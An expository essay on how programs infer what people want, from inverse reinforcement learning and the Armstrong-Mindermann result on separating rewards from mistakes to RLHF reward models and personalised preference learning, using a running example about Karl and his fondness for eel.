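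A program that only copies what Karl does is little use in situations where nobody has watched him. If it learns what he wants, it can predict what he would do there or work out what to do for him. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this research together with a similar tradition in economics. The largest application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

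Even if Karl never makes a mistake, many reward functions fit his behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour as good as any other. Other reward functions reward a means as if it were an end. Suppose that every evening Karl takes the north path to a bridge and walks on to a stall, where he eats eel worth 6 to him. The program could infer a reward of 6 for eating the eel, or it could infer 6 for taking the north path, 0 for walking on and eating, and −6 for turning back at the bridge. Under both, the whole trip is worth 6 and staying at home or turning back at the bridge is worth 0, so they explain his evenings equally well. But if the stall moves to the south path, Karl will go south only if he wants the eel. If he wants to take the north path, he will keep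 going north.

An observer can therefore settle the question by moving the stall. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine their reward function up to a constant. This assumes that the program correctly models how Karl's desires lead to his actions.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Most programs allow for occasional mistakes. They commonly use the same rule as the model of children's inferences, which is that the larger an option's advantage, the more often people choose it. This works well if the mistakes are random.

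Suppose that bread is worth 3 to Karl and eel is worth 2. One day in ten, the lid is on the eel barrel and he takes bread. On the other days the lid is off, and the smell tempts him into taking eel, which he regrets by two o'clock. A program that models his mistakes as random infers that eel is worth about 2.2 more to him than bread, since 2.2 is the natural logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds that he takes eel. Data from another thousand lunches would only increase its confidence in this wrong estimate.

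*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A program that models his mistakes as random can't distinguish these explanations. One that wrongly models him as caring too much about the short term may infer that he enjoys writing all night, and delete the paper so that he can write it again.

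### Five accounts of one lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could learn if it assumed nothing about how a person makes mistakes. They describe the person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour, mistakes included. The person's policy π says what they would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if

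p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume the program knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. Their one-line proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever the reward function is.

For Karl's lunch, π is to take bread if the lid is on and eel if it is off. At least five accounts produce exactly this behaviour.

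| Account | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Bread 3, eel 2 | Takes the food with the higher reward, but takes eel if he smells it |
| Perfect maximiser | 1 for bread with the lid on or eel with it off, 0 for anything else | Always takes the food with the higher reward |
| Perfect minimiser | −1 for bread with the lid on or eel with it off, 0 for anything else | Always takes the food with the lower reward |
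| Empty reward | 0 for everything | Takes bread with the lid on and eel with it off, whatever the reward |
| Reversed temptation | Bread −3, eel −2 | Takes the food with the lower reward, but takes eel if he smells it |

The perfect maximiser wants to do exactly what Karl does, so he never makes a mistake. Rawat and Rust describe a similar trick, which fits any behaviour perfectly by setting the reward for each act to the logarithm of how often the person does it.

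How a friend should help Karl depends on which account is right. If he is tempted, she should keep the lid on the barrel. If he is a perfect maximiser, she should leave the barrel alone, because he gets what he most wants every day. If he is a perfect minimiser, she should swap his plate for the other food at every meal. On the reversed temptation account, he should always have eel, and on the empty account, nothing she does matters. If she has no idea which food is better for him, tossing a coin halves the harm she might do compared with the worst possible choice, and she can't guarantee a larger reduction. Armstrong and Mindermann take a general version of this limit from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

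This is worse than the earlier problem of reweighting Karl's beliefs and utilities, because Karl maximised expected utility under every reweighting. Lewis would have excluded the perfect minimiser, since his interpreter must attribute to Karl good reasons for what he does. But Lewis expected people to be only roughly rational, so the interpreter still has to decide which of Karl's acts are mistakes, and Karl's policy doesn't determine which.

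### Why simplicity doesn't exclude them

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and the perfect minimiser seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Their argument has two steps.

Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward function. That takes only a short extra instruction, of length a, so

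K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

Anyone who has the policy can also build the perfect maximiser, the perfect minimiser or the empty account with a few more lines, of length b at most. For the maximiser, the lines would read "give 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, then take the act with the higher reward". So for each of these three accounts,

K(account) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair (p, R), including the shortest, so the three accounts are never more than a + b longer than the simplest explanation of what Karl does. Reversing an account takes only two minus signs, so reversed temptation is about as short as temptation.

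The result depends on the programming language. A language could use the single symbol 0 for the right account of Karl and need a million pages for every other account. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the basic steps be short, which seems fair. They also considered counting a program's running time as well as its length, but this would not rule out the empty account, which runs about as fast as the policy. Another suggestion was to require the planner and the reward function to be equally complex, but an interpreter could meet this requirement by using the empty account in some situations and the perfect maximiser in the others.

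However, an account that is nearly as short as the simplest one can still be much less probable. If a program halves an account's probability for each extra bit of length, an account that is 20 bits longer is about a million times less likely. Simplicity therefore favours the contrived accounts only if the right one is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but call this a conjecture. They reason that a sensible account contains everything in the policy and also divides it into wants and mistakes, which requires many detailed decisions. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of those people has to specify how much of each price was a mistake.

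The conjecture is plausible, but it would fail if people's brains kept wanting separate from choosing. The shortest description of their behaviour might then already separate the two. Shah, who introduced a repost of Armstrong's blog post on the subject, also warned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. He thought it was only suggestive about the complexity penalties programmers use in practice.

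A commenter on the post objected that a few obvious further assumptions would get rid of the contrived accounts. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich, though he could have stabbed himself. He thought this choice was enough to reject any account on which he wanted to be stabbed or didn't care. Armstrong replied that rejecting a few bad accounts is easy but leaves many others, and that adding examples until only the right account survives would amount to writing it by hand. The commenter is right that a few assumptions exclude a great many accounts. But his example relies on everyone already knowing that he didn't want to be stabbed. It would be much harder to find such an obvious example for Karl and the barrel.

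### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the programmer has to add "normative assumptions" about the reward function or the planner, which nobody could deduce from observation alone. One such assumption is that Karl isn't trying to do as badly as possible, and another is that smells tempt people. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is.

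The comparison is misleading if the aim is only to find out what Karl wants. "Karl wants bread" doesn't imply that he ought to have it. Many of the assumptions are also ordinary claims about human error. To find out whether students underestimate how long their papers will take, a psychologist can ask them when they expect to finish and then check when they do. She has to interpret their answers as honest forecasts, but she doesn't have to approve of finishing papers. The doctor on the marsh made a similar assumption, that people who ate eel only as a cure could be expected to stop when they learned that it cures nothing. Without that assumption, his test couldn't have shown who liked the taste.

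Temptation is harder. Suppose Karl nails the lid down at night, prises it up again at noon, and is sorry afterwards. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, the programmer still has to decide which action shows what he wants. If she chooses the nailing because she thinks people should live by their plans, she has made a value judgement. She could avoid it by reporting that he wants bread at night and eel at noon, but that is close to the perfect maximiser account, and it doesn't help his friend decide what to do about the lid.

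Even a purely factual assumption can lead a program to misread an unusual person. A programmer might reasonably assume that nobody wants the price of their chocolate to match their social security number. But if Karl loved such coincidences for their own sake, a program with this assumption would treat his favourite purchases as mistakes, and might prevent them to help him. A program that allows for mistakes can explain away his unusual desire even when his beliefs are sensible, whereas an interpreter who relies on charity does so by attributing an odd belief to him.

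Looking inside a person may help an observer infer what they want. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is playing with great confidence, and she matches his bet and shows her cards. She may want money and expect to win, judging by her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob and expect to lose, judging by his confidence, and so flatter him. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read her code to see whether she had used the cards or Bob's behaviour. The observer would first need to know that the part of the code labelled as an estimate from the cards really was one, and a human brain doesn't even have labels.

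### Using people's agreement about each other

People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong attributes this to natural selection reusing the same mental machinery. People all assess each other with the same type of machinery, and each person tends to assess others with the machinery they use on themselves. So nearly everyone, including the person concerned, will agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, or that a drunk person is worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong proposes the normative assumption that one person's view of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about what they really are.

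He admits the agreement is imperfect, and his paper with Mindermann gives examples. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So asking people to assess their own rationality wouldn't always give a stable answer.

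Agreement is also weaker evidence if people reach it in the same way. Suppose that 20 neighbours all say Karl eats eel to please his hosts, that each is right about such things 70 per cent of the time, and that nothing else favours either view. If they make their mistakes independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)²⁰, or about 23 million to 1. If they all used the same method on the same evidence, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for one neighbour alone. Even 7 to 3 may be too high for a desire that none of them shares, because their method starts from their own tastes.

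A person with unusual desires also has this machinery and applies it to himself. For most people, it hardly matters whether a program relies on the person's own account or the neighbours'. But Karl says that he loves eel, and his neighbours say that he is being polite. Armstrong's assumption counts both views as evidence but doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Giving more weight to Karl's view would protect his unusual desires, but also any illusions he has about himself.

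Armstrong's answer is more useful for recognising mistakes. The neighbours may not understand loving eel, but they can see that Karl is drunk, or hear him curse himself after lunch. If people with rare desires show regret and relief much as others do, a program can learn from the neighbours which of his acts Karl regrets, and ignore their opinions about what anyone could want. This would not help someone whose regret looks like boredom.

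### Learning the mistakes along with the reward

Some researchers have tried to write programs that infer a person's mistakes and reward together. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) gave their program a list of errors to look for, including false belief and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a pleasure d minutes away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

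Suppose that k is 1 and that Karl values a vegetarian café at 10 and a donut at 6. The café is five minutes from his home, and the donut shop, on the same road, is three minutes away. When he is at home, the café's discounted value is 10/6, or about 1.7, and the donut's is 6/4, or 1.5, so he sets off for the café. When he reaches the donut shop, the donut has its full value of 6, but the café is still two minutes away and has a value of only 10/3, or about 3.3, so he eats the donut. If he had foreseen this, he might have taken a longer road that avoided the shop.

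The program of Evans and colleagues calculates how probable a person's route would be under many combinations of desires, beliefs and impatience. In one test, a simulated diner ate at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The program calculated a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the café, whereas a program without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. When a noodle shop on the diner's route was closed, the program also accounted for the possibility that the diner had wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed.

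Evans and colleagues then asked people to explain similar routes. In an experiment with 120 participants, who had already seen the diner choose the café on two earlier trips, the most popular explanations were that the diner was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the program interprets people roughly as other people do, though not that either is right, since the diner had no real desires to discover. Participants gave lower ratings to the idea that a liking for long walks explained the longer route. That was sensible, since the diner had taken efficient routes on the earlier trips. But a program that has seen only one trip by a keen walker could easily mistake the walk for self-control.

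The list of errors was also fixed in advance. Shah and colleagues tried to avoid needing such a list by training a neural network to imitate the person's planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they added the assumption that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. Someone who perfectly minimises their reward would also fit this assumption, so in one version they also assumed that the person was close to optimal. In another, they gave the program the true reward for some tasks, so that it could learn the person's mistakes there and allow for them in other tasks.

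Shah and colleagues ran tests with simulated people moving around a grid, some of them impatient, overconfident or short-sighted. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact method, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the mistakes. In 2019, they concluded that programs would need some built-in knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future. This partly reflects the networks they had. Better networks could reduce the inaccuracy, but they wouldn't remove the need for the extra assumptions.

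Those assumptions are riskier for an unusual person. The program has to learn about Karl's mistakes from a task where somebody already knows what he wants. If the programmer assumes he plays chess to win, but he plays to keep his bishops as long as possible, the program will learn that he is bad at planning. It may then discount what he does at lunch as evidence of what he wants.

### How wrong a model can be

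No program will have a perfect account of how Karl makes mistakes, so it matters how wrong that account can safely be. Skalse and Abate worked this out for the standard models in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They counted a program as safe if the best behaviour under the reward function it learned was always the same as under the true one.

A program that assumes people always act optimally is unsafe if they depart from that assumption in any way. One that uses the rule with random slips is safe as long as the person takes the best act in each situation more often than any other act, even if the slips follow a quite different rule. If Karl takes bread 60 per cent of the time because he prefers it, the program will correctly infer that he prefers bread. But at the open barrel Karl takes the worse food every time, which breaks the condition. Skalse and Abate also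 considered a stricter standard, on which the learned reward function must correctly rank every possible way of behaving, including the bad ones. To meet that standard, the program can be wrong only about how random the person is. So a program may learn which option Karl likes best and still get wrong how he would rank complicated mixtures of good and bad outcomes.

None of the standard models guarantees exactly the right recommendations if the program is wrong about how much the person discounts the future, or about what their acts lead to. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, because programmers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. They required the recommended behaviour to be exactly right, so they left open whether small errors would lead only to small mistakes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*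 (2024) reports that for a very wide class of models, even arbitrarily small errors of these kinds can prevent a guarantee of accurate inference. This doesn't mean that inferences usually fail.

Mistakes can also reveal what a person wants if the program accounts for them. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person could head for one of two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person would keep away from the hole whichever reward they preferred, so their behaviour wouldn't show their preference. An optimist would risk the hole to get the reward they prefer, so the program could infer which one that is.

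Uncertainty can help in a similar way. Suppose Karl throws an eel away whenever he thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that it has gone off. At exactly 20 per cent, eating the eel and throwing it away seem equally good to him, so he must think eating a bad eel is four times as bad as wasting a good one. An observer could not work this out by watching him deal only with obviously fresh and obviously rotten eels. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows that uncertain decisions like these make a person's preferences easier to identify, even if the person doesn't decide optimally.

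### Work since 2025

In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people who behave suboptimally, or on telling whether they do so because they can't optimise or because they believe false things. They say that a program can recover a unique reward function only with strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify. In one of their examples, Anderson and colleagues (2025) traced professional tennis players' suboptimal serving to false beliefs about which serves would work. They could do this because they assumed that a server wants to win the game, which is almost beyond dispute. It is usually harder to assume what someone wants for lunch.

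Much recent research explains people's mistakes by what they pay attention to, including *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that paying attention takes effort, so a person may sensibly choose to remain ignorant of small things. It provides a test of whether someone's choices in several environments fit this assumption. If they do, the method gives a set of desires and levels of effort that could explain the choices, rather than a single answer that the choices may not justify.

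*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of people's mistakes assume that a person behaves the same way throughout. Someone who has just moved to the marsh may try eel, soup and bread in turn to find out which he likes. A program that treats each choice as a sign of a settled taste will misread most of his choices.

People who show a robot how to do a task may attend closely to some features and neglect others. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks the person to attend to the neglected features and demonstrate again, and it gives the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about those features. Suppose Karl lays the table with the knives hanging over the edge. He may not have noticed, or he may like them that way. If he moves them when the robot asks him to think about the knives, he probably hadn't noticed. If he looks at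 them carefully and leaves them where they are, the robot has some reason to accept that he wants them there, even if few people would.

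## Learning from many people when one of them is unusual

A robot that lays Karl's table can ask him about the knives, but a company that builds a chatbot for millions of people usually trains it on the combined choices of a large group. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text how to continue whatever someone types. The company shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It uses their choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

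### One score for everybody

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that someone prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the earlier model of children's inferences with only two options. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A neural network calculates the scores, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

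Suppose 100 people ask what to do with a fresh eel. Ninety prefer the answer "smoke it", and ten, including Karl, prefer "eat it raw". These choices are most probable when the formula gives "smoke it" a probability of 0.9, which requires that answer to score ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than "eat it raw". If the company then adjusts the chatbot only to score highly, the chatbot will advise everyone to smoke their eel, rather than giving that advice nine times in ten.

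The reward model would have learned the same scores from 100 people who all preferred smoked eel and each pressed the wrong button one time in ten. Asking everybody 20 times doesn't help if the company pools the results, because about 200 of the 2,000 choices will favour raw eel in both cases. If the company keeps people's names, it can tell the cases apart. Karl chooses raw eel 20 times out of 20, and the probability that someone who prefers smoked eel would do that by slips alone is 1 in 10²⁰. But a model with one score per answer can't use this information, so it treats the settled taste of ten people as a small amount of noise in everyone's choices.

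### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a model learns when people differ in ways its data doesn't record. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who Karl is, how much he earns or the day of the week. They proved that the model ranks answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn at random, and a model flexible enough to learn any scores.

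With two answers, this amounts to a majority vote, and smoking wins by 0.9 to 0.1. With more answers, the minority can win. Suppose there are also nine sillier answers, such as burying the eel in the garden. The 90 people rank smoking first, raw eel second and the silly answers below both. The other ten rank raw eel first and smoking last.

- Smoking beats each of the ten other answers with 90 per cent of people, so its Borda count is 0.9.
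- Raw eel beats smoking with only 10 per cent of people, but it beats the nine silly answers with everyone. Its Borda count is (0.1 + 9) / 10 = 0.91.

The chatbot now advises everybody to eat eel raw, although 90 people in 100 would rather smoke it.

The ten may not want to bury their eels. If smoked eel was their true second choice and they had said so, it would have won with a Borda count of 0.99. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the ten did so, a company that took them at their word would be wrong about what they want.

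The choices also don't show how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which the American government gives to students from poor families. Suppose reading about the grants lowers utility by 1 for each of 80 richer students and raises it by 50 for each of 20 poorer ones. Mentioning the grants raises average utility by 9.2, but the model learns to leave them out. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons like these, however many it has. They also warn that it could be dangerous to give way to whoever has the most extreme preferences. And to calculate an average, the company must compare how strongly different people want things, which their choices don't show.

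They propose giving each answer a spread of possible scores, which is wide where people disagree for hidden reasons. They tested this on a set of choices in which some people had judged how helpful an answer was and others how harmless. They estimated that the answers accounted for 53 per cent of the variation in scores across the combined set, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness choices alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness choices alone. A company could use this method to discover that people disagree about raw eel, but not that Karl is one of those who like it.

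### Working out what kind of person is choosing

To serve Karl, the program needs a reward function specific to him. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat the difference between people as a hidden quantity that the program has to infer. One neural network converts a few of a person's choices into a short list of numbers, with a measure of how uncertain each number is. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. A second network uses the list to score answers. Training adjusts both networks until they predict the person's other choices well, and a penalty keeps the lists from straying too far from a standard pattern.

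A simpler calculation shows why a few choices can be enough. Suppose 10 per cent of people prefer raw eel, the rest prefer it smoked, and everyone picks their favourite nine times out of ten. Before Karl chooses, the odds are 9 to 1 against his preferring raw eel. Each time he picks it, the odds in favour rise ninefold, so they are even after one choice and 9 to 1 in favour after two. If only 1 person in 1,000 preferred raw eel, the probability that Karl did would still reach 87 per cent after he picked it four times. A rarer preference therefore takes only a few more choices to infer, provided that the program's model already includes people who have it.

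Poddar and colleagues tested their method on simulated people. In one test, two people agreed about the best and worst of four kinds of pet but disagreed about the two in between. Given one to four of a person's other choices, the program predicted all of the disputed choices correctly, while a single reward model got 63 per cent right. In a harder test, four people judged answers by different standards, such as honesty or helpfulness. The program predicted 61 per cent of their choices correctly and the single model 53 per cent. In a version with only two of these people, the program still did better than the single model after the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices it used to identify the person. However, the program had been trained on choices from every kind of person in these tests.

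### Shared components and personal weights

Two papers from 2025 build each person's reward function out of parts that everybody shares. For person i, question x and answer y, the reward is

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ φ₁(x, y) + wᵢ₂ φ₂(x, y) + … + wᵢₖ φₖ(x, y)

The φs are the shared components, each of which scores the answer on a quality such as brevity or friendliness. The ws are weights for how much each component matters to the person. Suppose a curt answer scores 5 for brevity and 1 for friendliness, and a chatty one scores 1 and 4. With weights of 0.8 for brevity and 0.2 for friendliness, the interpreter prefers the curt answer by 4.2 to 1.6. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, Karl prefers the chatty one by 3.4 to 1.8.

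The program learns the components and the weights together from the choices of many people. For a new person, it keeps the components fixed and estimates only the weights, which takes far fewer choices than learning a whole reward function. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows negative weights and only discourages very large weights. Its program also picks the questions whose answers it is least able to predict. With 15 such questions it did as well as with more than 40 chosen at random.

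The shared components serve much the same purpose as Lewis's common basic values, but they require less agreement. Lewis's single system of values had to give the taste of raw eel one value for both Karl and the interpreter. If one component measures how much a dish tastes of raw eel, Karl can give it a weight of 6 and the interpreter can give it −2, in the version that allows negative weights. People have to care about the same list of things, but not to the same degree or even in the same direction. The list also comes from data, whereas Lewis's interpreter started from her own values, so two programmers who disapproved of each other's tastes would get the same components if they ran the same program on the same choices.

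The components can't be read as a list of basic desires, though, because different sets of components can produce the same predictions. The program could double every score on one component and halve everyone's weight for it, and all its predictions would stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues note that it could also blend components into new ones and adjust the weights to match. Someone who picks eel recipes for the taste and someone who picks them to help his joints could have identical weights. The formula also assumes that mistakes are random, so the weights can't separate what people want from the mistakes they regularly make. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone never separates the two.

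On average, the method predicts well. Bose and colleagues tested it on people who had played no part in learning the components:

| Data | Choices from each new person | Single model | Shared components |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, 1,000 simulated people with very diverse tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 real people | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM, 643 real people from many countries | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

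Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their version on 28 volunteers. After each volunteer had made 15 choices, the program adapted the answers of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to that person's taste. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 per cent of the time, but with so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 77 per cent.

These are all averages, and a method can have a good average without capturing anything specific to a person. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual people's criteria, models given no information about the person still chose correctly 70 to 75 per cent of the time. Many of the criteria overlapped with what almost everyone wants, such as a clear structure. A model given each person's criteria was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

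### Scores for people with rare tastes

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) reported results separately for people whose tastes were rare in the training data. They trained on 20 choices from each person in two sets of simulated people. The first set, from PersonalLLM, had 100 people, and the researchers defined the minority as the 15 whose choices the others would have agreed with least often. The second, called DSP, had 500 people who each liked one of five styles of answer. Sixty per cent liked an academic style, 25 per cent liked a business style, and 5 per cent liked each of the three minority styles, one of which was literary.

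| Method | PersonalLLM: minority | PersonalLLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Hidden type, as in Poddar and colleagues | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| A learned code for each person | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| The same, giving minority choices extra weight | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Method of Zhao and colleagues | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

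On the DSP data, the method that infers a hidden type was right about the minorities only 31 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. It had learned what most people like and applied this to people who like something else, much as an interpreter does when she projects her own tastes onto Karl. Its inventors had reported far better results, but with only two or four kinds of people to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues were also testing it as a competitor to their own method and may not have got the best results out of it.

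One example involves a simulated person who likes a literary style. The question was what a person needs for a successful job hunt, and one of the answers was in rhyme. The model with a learned code for each person scored the rhyming answer 3.77 below a plain one, which by the Bradley-Terry formula is a predicted 2 per cent chance that this person would choose it. The new method scored the rhyming answer 0.66 above the plain one, a predicted chance of 66 per cent.

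Zhao and colleagues first train a model on everybody, then train copies of it further on each minority, so that every group has a specialist. They then train a final model to reproduce each specialist's judgements for its own group. This model needs group labels only during training. One of their checks shows that the minorities' choices contained enough information for accurate prediction. A model given extra training on the DSP minorities predicted their choices correctly 83 per cent of the time, though its accuracy for the majority fell to 49 per cent.

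The gap between common and rare tastes may be smaller among real people. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports a test on the PRISM data in which the program sorted people into groups, each supplying between 18 and 930 choices. Its accuracy was 65.3 per cent over all choices and 65.2 per cent when every group counted equally, so it did about as well for small groups as for large ones. But both figures average over the people within each group, so if the program had put Karl in with people who merely resembled him, its mistakes about him would hardly show.

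Even the minorities in the simulations weren't very unusual. Five per cent of 500 is 25 people with exactly the same taste, enough to train a specialist. If Karl is the only person who likes the smell of wet slate for its own sake, his group has one member and 20 choices. Estimates from so few choices are uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating a person's weights as exact and for estimating them without using the patterns found in other people. Using those patterns should help with most newcomers, but it could make the estimate for Karl less accurate, just as a survey showing that few people love eel makes it harder to believe that he does.

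### A desire that the components leave out

Better estimates of Karl's weights won't help if no component measures what he cares about. Suppose a program that recommends lunches has learned only two components, how filling and how cheap a meal is, because everyone in its training data cared only about those. Karl cares only about whether the meal contains eel, which neither component measures.

| Dish | Filling | Cheap | Eel |
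|---|---|---|---|
| Eel pie | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Pork pie | 3 | 1 | No |
| Eel broth | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Onion broth | 1 | 2 | No |

At first the program offers Karl eel pie or onion broth, and he always takes the pie. If the weights must add up to 1, a weight of 1 for filling food and 0 for cheap food best explains his choices. This ordinary desire fits everything Karl has done, so the program wrongly predicts, with 88 per cent confidence, that he will prefer pork pie to eel broth.

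Suppose the program then offers Karl pork pie or eel broth, as often as it offered the first pair, and he takes the broth every time. A weight that makes his choices of eel pie more probable now makes his choices of eel broth less probable. The best compromise is 1/3 for filling and 2/3 for cheap, which gives all four dishes a score of 5/3. The program therefore predicts that Karl will choose at random, although he has taken the eel at every meal. Observing another thousand lunches would not change this, and neither would allowing negative weights.

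Negative weights help if Karl wants the opposite of what a component measures. If he likes expensive food, Shenfeld and colleagues' version can give cheapness a negative weight. Bose and colleagues' rule doesn't allow negative weights, so unless another component rewards expense, the program can learn at most that Karl doesn't mind what he pays.

The PersonalLLM tests can't show how often real people's desires fall outside the components, because the researchers made each simulated person's taste by adding up the same ten reward models in different proportions. Some of the real people in the Reddit and PRISM data may well have had such desires, but Bose and colleagues report only averages for those datasets.

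The programmer could add a component for eel. But Shenfeld and colleagues found that using more than six components improved average accuracy only a little on a partly simulated version of PRISM, and a component that only Karl needs would hardly affect an average. She could instead train a separate model on Karl's choices alone, though in their tests this approach needed about 25 times as much data to do equally well.

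She would also need a reason to suspect that something was missing. The clearest sign would be that Karl always takes the eel pie over the pork pie, since the two have the same scores and the program predicts that he will pick each half the time. But a program that chooses its own questions, as Shenfeld and colleagues' does, would have no basis for offering him that pair. It selects choices whose outcome depends on weights that are still uncertain, and its prediction for this choice is the same whatever the weights. Somebody would have to offer Karl the two pies for another reason, or he would have to mention the eel himself.
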